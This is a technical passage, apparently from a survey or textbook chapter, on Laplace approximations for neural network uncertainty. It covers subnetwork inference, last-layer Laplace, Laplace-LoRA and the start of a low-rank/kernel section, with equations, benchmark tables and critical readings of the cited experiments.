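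The tie on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that structure stops mattering in larger networks. Fifen and colleagues built the GGN from only 200 training images and scaled it up to represent the full set of 50,000. With ten outputs each, 200 images can inform at most 2,000 of the 672,890 directions. Along the rest, the posterior variance is the prior's $1/\lambda$, which the diagonal and KFAC both reproduce easily. A GGN from the whole training set would contain more correlations that the two methods could misrepresent. The Fashion-MNIST experiment also used 200 images, but its network has far fewer weights, so the data shaped a larger part of the posterior.

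*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) argues for simplifying further by giving all weights the same variance. It cites *Laplace Redux* as showing that diagonal and last-layer versions often match or beat more faithful ones. But when *Laplace Redux* directly compared three matrix structures, the diagonal had the worst log-likelihood, and the full matrix was clearly the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

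## A small set of weights with all their correlations

The full covariance matrix fits in memory if it covers few enough weights. In subnetwork inference, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) treat a small subset of the weights (the subnetwork) as uncertain, keep every correlation within it, and fix all the other weights at their MAP values. They argue that an accurate covariance over less than one per cent of the weights preserves more of the network's uncertainty than a crude covariance over all of them.

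They argue that many of a network's weights are redundant. Around a trained solution, many directions in weight space leave the predictions unchanged, and other researchers had removed large shares of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. If several weights have nearly the same effect on the output, treating only one of them as uncertain may be enough.

The two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, where the diagonal approximation doubled the predictive variance, is a best case for the argument. The full posterior's variance at $x=1$ is 0.00995. Fixing $w_2$ and treating only $w_1$ as uncertain gives $1/101=0.0099$, which is almost the same because the two weights affect the output identically at every input.

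Weights that look redundant on the training data can affect predictions differently at other inputs. The linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, trained on 100 examples at the input $(1,1)$, has the same precision matrix as the two-weight network. At the new input $(1,-1)$, the full posterior gives a variance of 2, while a subset holding only $w_1$ gives 0.0099 and the diagonal is hardly better at 0.0198. The approach therefore needs a subset that captures the variance at the inputs where uncertainty matters, and finding one is the hard part of the method.

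Later work supports the premise that some weights can stay fixed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared networks with only some weights uncertain to networks with all weights uncertain, under four kinds of approximate inference. The fully uncertain networks did not consistently predict better, and at least one partly uncertain network usually outperformed them.

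### Train, select, infer, predict

The method has four steps.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, or take one that is already trained.
2. Select a set $S$ of $s$ weights, with $s$ much smaller than $D$.
3. Compute the GGN for those weights alone and invert it. With $J_{S,n}$ for the $s$ columns of the Jacobian that belong to $S$, the precision matrix is
$$P_S=\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_{S,n}^\top\Lambda_nJ_{S,n}+\lambda_SI,$$
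where $\lambda_S$ is a prior precision that Daxberger and colleagues scale down in proportion to the subset's size.
4. Predict with the whole network, linearised in the selected weights only. The output keeps its MAP value as the mean, and its covariance is $J_S(x_*)\,P_S^{-1}J_S(x_*)^\top$.

The matrix in step 3 takes memory proportional to $s^2$ and computation proportional to $s^3$, whatever the size of the network around it. The resulting distribution over all the weights is

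$$q_S(w)=\mathcal N\big(w_S;\hat w_S,P_S^{-1}\big)\prod_{r\notin S}\delta(w_r-\hat w_r),$$

where $\delta$ stands for a spike that puts all the probability on a single value.

Subnetwork inference resembles weight pruning, but it sets some weights' variances to zero instead of their values, so those weights still contribute to every prediction. The two methods also select weights differently, because pruning is meant to preserve accuracy and subnetwork inference is meant to preserve calibration. For example, a large weight that the data determine precisely matters a great deal for accuracy but adds little to the error bars, so pruning would keep it and subnetwork inference would fix it at its trained value.

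*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) writes the weights as $w=\hat w+V\mu$, where $V$ has $s$ columns and only the $s$ numbers in $\mu$ are uncertain. Choosing a subset of weights is the special case in which each column of $V$ contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. In general, the columns of $V$ can be directions that combine many weights.

### The Wasserstein selection rule

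The ideal subset would give the predictions closest to the full posterior's at all possible inputs. Daxberger and colleagues considered this too difficult to calculate, so they compared the two distributions over the weights instead. The usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is not properly defined here because a spike has no density, so they used the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

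For two Gaussians with the same mean and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, this distance has a closed form:

$$W_2^2=\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The distance can still be used when $\Sigma_2$ has rows and columns of zeros for the fixed weights. But each weight's contribution depends on all the others, so minimising the distance exactly would mean searching through every possible subset.

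Assuming that the weights are independent makes the problem easy. Let $\sigma_d^2$ be the marginal variance of weight $d$, meaning its variance when all the other weights are free to vary too. Let $m_d$ be 1 if the subset includes the weight and 0 if not. Then $\Sigma_1$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_d^2$, $\Sigma_2$ is diagonal with entries $m_d\sigma_d^2$, and the trace becomes a sum:

$$W_2^2=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(\sigma_d^2+m_d\sigma_d^2-2m_d\sigma_d^2\big)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma_d^2\,(1-m_d).$$

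Only the dropped weights add to the total, each by its variance, which is the expected squared error from replacing a one-dimensional Gaussian with its mean. Keeping the $s$ weights with the largest marginal variances therefore minimises the total.

The independence assumption matters more here than it first seems to. In their appendix, Daxberger and colleagues treat the inverse of the selected block of $P$ as equal to the selected block of $P^{-1}$. This holds only if the selected weights are uncorrelated with the dropped ones. In the two-weight network, the marginal variance of $w_1$ is 0.50, but it falls to 0.0099 once $w_2$ is fixed. So the derivation ranks weights by their marginal variances, which step 3 may then greatly reduce.

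Exact marginal variances also require inverting the full matrix, which the method exists to avoid, so Daxberger and colleagues estimate them in one of two ways. The first is the diagonal Laplace approximation, $\sigma_d^2\approx1/P_{dd}$. The second is a diagonal version of SWAG, which continues training for a while and measures how much each weight moves. They needed SWAG for their image classifiers because the diagonal Laplace estimate picked out weights attached to dead units, which have no effect on the output. In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) later disputed the selection rule and proved that subsets underestimate the full posterior's predictive variance.

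Daxberger and colleagues reject the diagonal approximation for inference but use it to select the subset, which they acknowledge looks inconsistent. They argue that errors do less damage in selection. A poor ranking puts some less useful weights into the subset, but the method still calculates the full covariance of the chosen weights, whereas a diagonal approximation used for inference distorts the variance of every prediction. In support, they show that selected subsets beat both a diagonal covariance over all the weights and subsets picked at random.

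### Regression with small networks

The first comparison uses a regression problem with one input variable and training points in two separate clusters, so good error bars should widen in the gap between them. The network has two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and 2,600 weights, few enough to calculate the full covariance as a reference. Daxberger and colleagues compared this reference with a diagonal covariance over all the weights, a full covariance over the last layer, and full covariances over 50, 3 and 1 per cent of the weights (1,300, 78 and 26). They picked each subset once by the rule and once at random. Every version used the linearised network, so they all predicted the same mean and differed only in their error bars.

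The subsets kept more of the full posterior's uncertainty between the clusters than the diagonal or the last layer did. Even random subsets did so, but at the smaller sizes the selection rule preserved more than random choice. The comparison isolates the effect of correlations, since nothing else changed, but it was judged by eye from plots of a single problem. The network was also small enough to rank weights by their exact marginal variances, so the result does not cover the approximate variances that larger networks need.

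In their second experiment, Daxberger and colleagues tested whether it is better to treat part of a large network as uncertain or all of a small one. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units on three tabular datasets (wine, kin8nm and protein), which have about 1,400 to 41,000 training examples. They used the standard splits and the middle-third "gap" splits of Foong and colleagues. On wine, the four networks have 600, 1,200, 3,100 and 11,200 weights. For each larger network, they used the diagonal Laplace estimate to select subsets of weights equal in size to each smaller network, so that the covariance matrices had equal dimensions. They chose the prior precision on validation data.

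With all weights uncertain, the largest networks usually had the best test log-likelihood, except on the gap versions of wine and protein. They were still the best when they had only as many uncertain weights as the small networks. On three of the six tests, log-likelihood rose abruptly as the subset grew and then levelled off, which would fit a network whose useful variance is in a minority of its weights. Daxberger and colleagues concluded that, for the same computation, a subset of a large network's weights is better than all the weights of a small one, since computing the GGN takes longer than training.

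However, larger networks may also predict the mean better, so their advantage may not come entirely from the error bars. Daxberger and colleagues chose these three datasets because the quality of the uncertainty made the most difference on them. On most of the other standard datasets in this collection, adding uncertainty gave a worse log-likelihood than the plain MAP network's.

### ResNet-18 on rotated digits and corrupted photographs

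The main test used ResNet-18. The largest subset the researchers could handle had 42,438 of the network's 11.2 million weights (0.38 per cent), and the subset's matrix took up about 7.2 gigabytes. They trained the network on unmodified images and tested it on MNIST digits rotated by up to 180 degrees and CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives the average NLL over three training runs (uniform guessing would score 2.30).

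| Method | MNIST, upright | MNIST, 30° | MNIST, 60° | MNIST, 180° | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, level 1 | CIFAR-10, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0.01 | 0.39 | 4.29 | 7.43 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 3.03 |
| Diagonal Laplace, sampled | 0.04 | 0.44 | 4.11 | 7.10 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 3.20 |
| Dropout | 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.54 | 6.87 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 2.71 |
| SWAG | 0.01 | 0.30 | 2.95 | 6.61 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 2.31 |
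| VOGN | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.92 | 2.71 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.01 | 0.28 | 3.60 | 7.16 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| Random subset | 0.01 | 0.36 | 3.85 | 6.63 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.82 |
| Selected subset | 0.07 | 0.42 | 2.10 | 3.32 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 1.47 |

Dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results. SWAG fits a Gaussian with a diagonal plus low-rank covariance to the weights visited during training, and VOGN learns a diagonal Gaussian as it trains.

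The selected subset helps most on the least familiar images, halving the MAP network's NLL at the highest level of corruption. It beats every other method from corruption level 2 upwards, ties with the ensemble at level 1, and does worse than the ensemble on clean photographs. Daxberger and colleagues say that it beat every other method at all corruption levels, but the tie at level 1 contradicts this.

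On MNIST, the extra uncertainty makes the selected subset do worse than the MAP network on upright digits and on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees. Both classify about 99 per cent of upright digits correctly, but the subset's calibration error on them is 0.05, against 0.00 for the MAP network, so it is underconfident on these easy cases. From 45 degrees it does better than every method except VOGN, which beats it from 60 degrees onwards. At 180 degrees, even the selected subset and VOGN score worse than uniform guessing.

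The comparison with ensembles also depends on the measure. At the worst corruption level, the selected subset has a calibration error of 0.16, the ensemble 0.17 and the MAP network 0.31. But linearised predictions are about as accurate as the MAP network's, and the ensemble has a lower error rate, 37 per cent against 41. The ensemble also has a better Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer) at every level of corruption.

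The comparison with diagonal Laplace matters most for the argument about correlations, but it is not a fair one. Daxberger and colleagues drew 16 sets of weights from the diagonal Gaussian and ran the original network with each, but used the linearised network for the subsets. Immer and colleagues showed that running the original network with sampled weights can by itself damage predictions badly, so the difference between 3.20 and 1.47 does not measure the value of correlations. Daxberger and colleagues suggest that their results contradict the argument by Farquhar, Smith and Gal that deep networks can do without correlated weights. However, the evidence that avoids this problem comes from a network with only two hidden layers, and the argument concerns deep networks. Daxberger and colleagues concluded that the question needs more research.

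The random subset is a better control. It has the same size, a full covariance and linearised predictions, but it improves only a little on the MAP network, scoring 0.43 against 0.46 on clean photographs and 2.82 against 3.03 at the worst corruption. So the choice of weights makes a large difference on a deep network. However, the researchers list the selected subset, but not the random one, among the methods whose prior precision they tuned.

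The evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs is mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, Daxberger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 for the selected subset, 0.86 for the MAP network and 0.91 for the ensemble. The subset therefore did not help the network detect unfamiliar photographs, although it did reduce overconfidence on corrupted ones. With MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the selected subset scored 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the MAP network, 0.75 for the random subset and 0.97 for SWAG.

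### Subset size and memory

The covariance matrix for 42,438 weights takes as much memory as about 160 copies of ResNet-18, so comparing it with a five-network ensemble is unfair to the ensemble. Daxberger and colleagues therefore tested ensembles of up to 55 networks. Performance stopped improving at around 15 members, and at large rotations and severe corruptions the ensembles' log-likelihood never reached that of the selected subset. When there are few classes, the subset also needs less computation per prediction than a large ensemble, because it requires one forward pass plus one backward pass per class, while an ensemble requires a forward pass per member.

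Shrinking the subset saves most of the memory. The researchers tried sizes from 100 to about 40,000 weights, using the settings they had chosen for the largest. Performance declined smoothly as the subset got smaller. With 1,000 weights, about 0.01 per cent of the network, it was still competitive with the ensemble. The matrix takes only 4 megabytes at that size, and 40 kilobytes with 100 weights.

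This is useful for anyone who wants error bars with little compute, but the sweep had no full posterior for ResNet-18 to compare against. We therefore can't tell from it whether 1,000 weights capture most of that posterior's predictive variance or simply add a helpful amount of uncertainty on unfamiliar images.

In a further test on ResNet-50, with 23.5 million weights, a subset of 39,190 weights (0.167 per cent) improved on the MAP network's log-likelihood and calibration on rotated digits. Daxberger and colleagues say the method's main limit is that the subset cannot grow along with the network. Keeping every correlation means that memory grows with the square of the subset's size, and including one per cent of ResNet-18's weights would take about 50 gigabytes. They note that any subset that fits in memory is a tiny share of a modern transformer's weights. In a model with seven billion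 weights, 40,000 are 0.0006 per cent. They found the results with very small subsets somewhat encouraging, and named better weight selection as a main task for future research.

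## Only the last layer or the adapter weights

Ranking weights by variance requires an estimate for every weight, and for ResNet-18 the estimate that needed the least compute picked out weights attached to dead units. Choosing weights by their place in the network avoids the ranking. The usual choice is the final linear layer, which gives last-layer Laplace. For a language model fine-tuned on a small dataset, another choice is the adapter weights, small matrices that fine-tuning adds to the frozen model. Fine-tuning changes only these weights, and a few thousand examples leave them much less certain than pretraining left the rest.

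The software library that accompanies *Laplace Redux* uses last-layer Laplace by default. Daxberger and colleagues recommend it for any pretrained network with a fully connected final layer, partly because it underfitted less than all-layer versions in their image tests. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) also call the last-layer variants the most practical.

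### Why the final layer is special

Write $\phi(x)$ for the $h$ numbers that reach the final layer, called the features, and $W$ for that layer's $C\times h$ weight matrix. A constant 1 among the features takes care of the biases. The network's output is

$$f(x,W)=W\phi(x),$$

which is linear in $W$. Over these weights the GGN is therefore the exact Hessian, however large the residuals are. The first-order expansion is also the network itself, so the linearised prediction involves no approximation. Sampling last-layer weights and running the original network gives the same output distribution as the linearised formula. The mismatch that reduced a sampled CIFAR-10 classifier to 22 per cent accuracy cannot arise.

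This is exact only if the features are correct, and in classification the Gaussian is still an approximation, as it is for any linearised network.

Prediction also becomes easier. The derivative of output $c$ is $\phi(x)$ with respect to row $c$ of $W$ and zero with respect to every other row. A forward pass already computes $\phi(x)$, so the method avoids the backward passes that make the full Jacobian slow to compute. With one output, the predictive variance is $\phi(x_*)^\top P^{-1}\phi(x_*)$, where $P$ now covers only the last layer.

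Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set. A plain ResNet-18 took 1.2 seconds and last-layer Laplace took 1.7 seconds. A diagonal approximation over all layers, which averaged the predictions of 20 sampled networks, took 100 seconds.

### Features, outputs and vocabularies

With $h$ features and $C$ outputs, the last layer has $hC$ weights, so its full covariance has $(hC)^2$ entries. KFAC needs only $h^2+C^2$, for one factor over the features and one over the outputs. This adds very little memory for a small image classifier. Daxberger and colleagues measured 11 megabytes for a Wide ResNet alone, 12 with last-layer KFAC, and 55 for an ensemble of five networks.

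The table gives memory at four bytes per entry. The first two rows use the feature width of ResNet-18. The third uses the width and 32,000-token vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from 2023. The last row keeps that width but uses a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a more typical size for later models.

| Features | Outputs | Last-layer weights | Full covariance | KFAC factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
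| 512 | 10 | 5,120 | 105 MB | 1 MB |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 1 TB | 5 MB |
| 4,096 | 32,000 | 131 million | 69,000 TB | 4.2 GB |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 524 million | 1,100,000 TB | 66 GB |

Last-layer Laplace takes little memory and computation when a network has few outputs, but a language model that predicts the next token has many. With 32,000 outputs, the KFAC factors take eight times as much memory as the layer itself, almost all of it for the output factor. The covariance of the logits for a single predicted token also has about a billion entries. Tasks with a fixed set of answers avoid these problems because the method can keep only the logits for those answers.

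### Confidence far from the training data

The main theoretical argument for last-layer Laplace concerns inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) within each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\delta$, the point $\delta x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the magnitude of a two-class network's logit grows linearly with $\delta$, so its confidence approaches 1 even though the input is unlike the training data. Hein and colleagues proved this in 2019 for almost every direction. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on validation data, only delays this overconfidence.

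Kristiadi and colleagues showed that uncertainty in the last layer is enough to stop this. In the final region the features have the form $\phi(\delta x)=\delta u+c$, with $u$ and $c$ fixed. The logit $\hat w^\top\phi$ grows like $\delta$, and so does its standard deviation $\sqrt{\phi^\top P^{-1}\phi}$. The probit approximation divides one by the other, apart from a constant that stops mattering, so the scaled logit $z$ levels off:

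$$|z(\delta x)|\;\to\;\frac{|\hat w^\top u|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,u^\top P^{-1}u}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v_{\min}}}.$$

Here $v_{\min}$ is the smallest posterior variance in any direction of the last layer's weights. The logistic function of the right-hand side is an upper limit on the confidence, and this limit is always below 1. The same paper proves a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers.

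The bound can be very loose. If $\hat w$ has length 2 and $v_{\min}$ is 1, it caps confidence at 0.96. If $v_{\min}$ is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 32, and the cap differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. More training data makes $v_{\min}$ smaller, so the theorem guarantees little for a well-trained classifier. The actual limit depends on the variance along $u$, which can be much larger than $v_{\min}$.

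Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, then tested it on images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100. Last-layer Laplace reduced average confidence on the noise from the MAP network's 98.9 per cent to 50.6 per cent, close to even odds. AUROC for telling noise from photographs rose from 0.11 to 0.995. Average confidence on the real photographs also fell, from 96 to 76 per cent.

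The proof covers only two classes. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace still did well on noise multiplied by 2,000, with 17 per cent confidence and an AUROC of 1.00. On ten classes of handwritten digits it failed, with 99.9 per cent confidence on the noise and an AUROC of 0.10, while KFAC over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.97. Kristiadi and colleagues overlook this failure when they conclude that all the Bayesian methods did well far from the data. They also chose the prior variance partly to give low confidence on uniform noise, so the noise tests favour the Laplace methods over the MAP network and temperature scaling. The theorem gives no guarantee for real unfamiliar images, because their pixel values are in the ordinary range.

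### Hospitals, countries and reviewers in WILDS

Daxberger and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on more realistic changes in the data in 2021. They used WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data come from different hospitals, regions or users than the training data. They took models that the creators of WILDS had already trained:

- DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, for finding tumours in tissue images from different hospitals and for classifying land use in satellite images into 62 categories;
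- DistilBERT, a small transformer, for detecting toxic comments and for rating the sentiment of product reviews;
- ResNet-18 for estimating the wealth of an area from satellite images, a regression task.

They used KFAC for the land-use task because a full covariance for 1,024 features and 62 classes would take about 16 gigabytes. The other four tasks had few enough outputs for a full covariance over the last layer. They chose both the prior precision and the temperature for temperature scaling by minimising NLL on validation data from the same sources as the training data.

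Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP networks on the whole, and roughly matched temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on data from new sources. This supports using it on pretrained models, including transformers. The case is weaker for classification, where temperature scaling did about as well with one parameter and no covariance matrix. The regression task has no logits to rescale, so the ensemble was the only competing method there. The ensembles were unusual because Daxberger and colleagues built them from the released models, which differed in training method and accuracy, so the comparison with them does not isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The experiment included no Laplace approximation over more than the last layer, so it does not measure how much is lost by holding the earlier layers fixed.

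### Uncertainty in the earlier layers

The main objection to last-layer Laplace is that it treats the features as known. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to the features of a familiar one, the two inputs get identical error bars. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from ensembles of complete networks, which differ in their features as well as in their last layers.

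In the two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, last-layer Laplace treats only $w_2$ as uncertain. After one training example at $x=1$, with noise variance and prior precision both 1, it gives a predictive variance of 1/2 at that input, compared with 2/3 under the full posterior. With the 100 examples used earlier, the two variances are almost equal, so in this network leaving out the uncertainty in $w_1$ matters mainly when data are scarce.

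*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) restores part of the missing variance without enlarging the matrix to be inverted. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs, and a Gaussian process with this kernel gives the same predictive variance as full linearised Laplace. The method approximates this kernel using only last-layer features.

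Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to all the earlier weights. The method fits a matrix $M$ that predicts this gradient from the features, by least squares over the training data:

$$\min_M\sum_{n=1}^N\lVert g(x_n)-M\phi(x_n)\rVert^2 .$$

Substituting $M\phi(x)$ for $g(x)$ in the full posterior's formula, with prior precision 1, gives the predictive variance

$$\phi(x_*)^\top\Big(\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_n\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top+(I+M^\top M)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\phi(x_*).$$

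Ordinary last-layer Laplace uses $I$ in place of $(I+M^\top M)^{-1}$. The correction therefore widens the prior on the last layer, most along features associated with large gradients in the earlier layers. In the two-weight network the two gradients are equal, so $M=1$, and the variance after one example is $1/(1+\tfrac12)=2/3$, which is exactly the variance under the full posterior.

$M^\top M$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $I+M^\top M$ is at least as large as $I$ and its inverse is at most $I$. The precision can therefore only fall, and the predictive variance is never below that of an ordinary last layer with the same prior and noise. This guarantee does not extend to the full posterior, but a separate bound limits the difference from it by how badly $M$ predicts the earlier gradients on the training inputs and at the new one. Because the method learns $M$ from training data, the prediction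 is least reliable at unfamiliar inputs, where the extra variance matters most.

$M$ has a row for every earlier weight, but the method never stores it. Instead, it compresses the gradients with a random projection and keeps only a triangular factor of $I+M^\top M$, which is the same size as the last-layer covariance. Prediction then takes the same computation as for an ordinary last layer, but the set-up takes more because it requires gradients through the whole network. In the regression tests, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues reduced the set-up computation by using a random 40 per cent of the training data, with almost no change in the results.

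The next table gives their main results. The regression networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was convolutional. The CIFAR-10 rows use the subsampled version.

| Test | Ordinary last layer | Enriched last layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, NLL | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.48 |
| Concrete, NLL | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Energy, NLL | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Power, NLL | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
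| Wine, NLL | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The enriched version improved on the ordinary last layer in every row, though the gains on images were small. The largest gains came in the Wheel bandit, a test in which a program repeatedly chooses among five actions and must explore to find a large reward hidden in a small region. Regret, the reward lost to poor choices relative to choosing at random, fell from 55.8 to 21.8 in the hardest setting. When the network was trained on red wines and tested with white wines as the unfamiliar inputs, AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96.

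It is hard to attribute all of this improvement to the earlier layers. Variational Bayesian last layers, a method that learns a Gaussian over the last layer while the network trains, scored 24.4 on the same bandit and 0.95 on the wine data without using earlier-layer gradients. The regression protocol also describes a search over the noise variance but none over the prior variance, so widening the ordinary last layer's prior might have closed some of the gap. The regression networks have only a few thousand weights, few enough to compute the full posterior, but the benchmark tables omit it. The tables therefore show better predictive quality, but not how closely each approximation matches the full posterior.

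### Laplace over LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a language model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$ it learns a correction,

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $A$ reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, typically 8, and $B$ expands them to the output size. (This $A$ is unrelated to the KFAC factor of the same name.) A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its rank-8 adapter has 65,536. A Gaussian prior centred on zero also has a natural meaning here, because an adapter of zeros leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

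Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, were the first to design a Bayesian method for these weights. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, treats $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers and applies KFAC to each. LLaMA2-7B with rank-8 adapters has about 6 million trainable weights, so a full covariance would take about 144 terabytes. The KFAC factors are still too large, because each adapter matrix has one side of length 4,096, and the factor for that side is as big as the original weight matrix. Laplace-LoRA therefore builds and stores the large factor in low-rank form from the start. This added between 1 and 5 per cent to the memory used for fine-tuning.

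An adapter is a matrix version of the two-weight network, so KFAC ignores the correlation between $A$ and $B$. Linearisation is exact for the last layer's own weights but not for an adapter on that layer, because the output is linear in $A$ and in $B$ separately but not in both together.

Yang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with two versions of it, one that treats only the output layer's adapter as uncertain and one that treats all adapters as uncertain. The tasks were two sizes of Winogrande (choosing which of two words completes a sentence), two sets of school science questions (ARC), OpenBookQA and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The model only had to pick one of a few answers, so the size of the vocabulary was not a problem. The table gives test NLL. For the first three columns, they had no validation set and chose the prior precision by maximising the marginal likelihood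 on the training data. For the last three, they trained on 80 per cent of the data and tuned the prior precision, or the temperature, on the rest.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Last layer | All adapters | Temperature scaling, tuned | Last layer, tuned | All adapters, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Winogrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
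| ARC, hard | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARC, easy | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Covering all the adapters was far better than covering only the last layer when there was no validation data. With validation data, the advantage mostly vanished, and temperature scaling did nearly as well as either. The two halves of the table come from different checkpoints, but that does not explain the change on medium Winogrande. The fine-tuned model's NLL there was worse in the set-up with validation data, at 2.43, while the last-layer version's NLL fell from 1.45 to 0.56. The last layer's poor results without validation data were therefore largely due to the width of its prior.

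Much of the gain also comes from removing extreme overconfidence. The model is right 67 per cent of the time on small Winogrande, and always reporting 67 per cent confidence would score 0.63, close to the all-adapter version's 0.60.

Yang and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA on four subjects from MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions. Applying the Laplace approximation to all the adapter weights reduced NLL from 1.90 to 1.35 in computer science and from 2.12 to 1.74 in law. Applying it to only the last layer barely helped, with NLLs of 1.80 and 2.06. Uniform guessing gives an NLL of 1.39, so even the best version was worse than guessing in law, engineering and health.

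### Later work on uncertain adapters

Researchers have since questioned whether the variances should come from curvature. *BLoB* (2024) learns them by backpropagation during fine-tuning, along with the adapter's mean weights. The uncertainty can then affect the learned means, but unlike the Laplace approximation, the method can't be applied to an already fine-tuned model. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) can start from a finished adapter. It cites BLoB's finding that independent Gaussians on the entries of $A$ alone are enough for useful uncertainty estimates.

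If only $A$ is uncertain, the full weight matrix $W$ can vary only in directions that $B$ spans. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, $A$ has 32,768 uncertain entries. The two-weight network suggests why fixing $B$ loses little.

Two differences may explain why BLoB succeeds with independent Gaussians while Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a diagonal Laplace approximation over the adapters. BLoB optimises its variances jointly, which a diagonal Laplace approximation does not do, and Yang and colleagues treated both $A$ and $B$ as uncertain.

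Laplace-LoRA remains a standard method for comparison. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal language models, describes it with the same KFAC curvature, linearised logits and sampling from the resulting Gaussian. The benchmark's version centres the Gaussian on a checkpoint from ordinary fine-tuning, which it treats as the maximum-likelihood solution rather than the MAP estimate. In theory, the linearised model's posterior mean equals the trained weights only at the MAP estimate. At a maximum-likelihood solution, the prior would pull the mean towards zero, most strongly in directions that the fine-tuning data hardly determine. Laplace-LoRA keeps the mean at the trained weights, so the prior affects only the width of the error bars.

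## Low-rank and kernel approximations

Subnetwork, last-layer and adapter methods all assign uncertainty to particular weights. The two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ suggests that single weights and layers may be the wrong unit. With the 100 training examples used earlier, its GGN has eigenvalue 200 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 0 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both directions combine weights from different layers, and the first direction and its eigenvalue are enough to reconstruct the whole GGN.

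Each training example adds at most $C$ directions to the GGN, so the GGN's rank is at most $NC$. For ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this bound is 500,000 directions out of 11.2 million, or 4.5 per cent. Far fewer directions matter in practice. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) observes that the GGN's eigenvalues fall off rapidly, which makes a low-rank approximation particularly accurate.

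### The linearised network as a Gaussian process

The same economy appears if one looks at the network's outputs and ignores the weights. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. Any model that is linear in Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process. For the linearised network, the kernel is the neural tangent kernel,

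$$\kappa(x,x')=J(x)J(x')^\top,$$

a $C\times C$ matrix for each pair of inputs. The prior covariance of the outputs is $\kappa/\lambda$, because each weight has prior variance $1/\lambda$.

Applying the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a sum of matrices, to $P^{-1}$ gives the predictive covariance without any matrix of size $D$:

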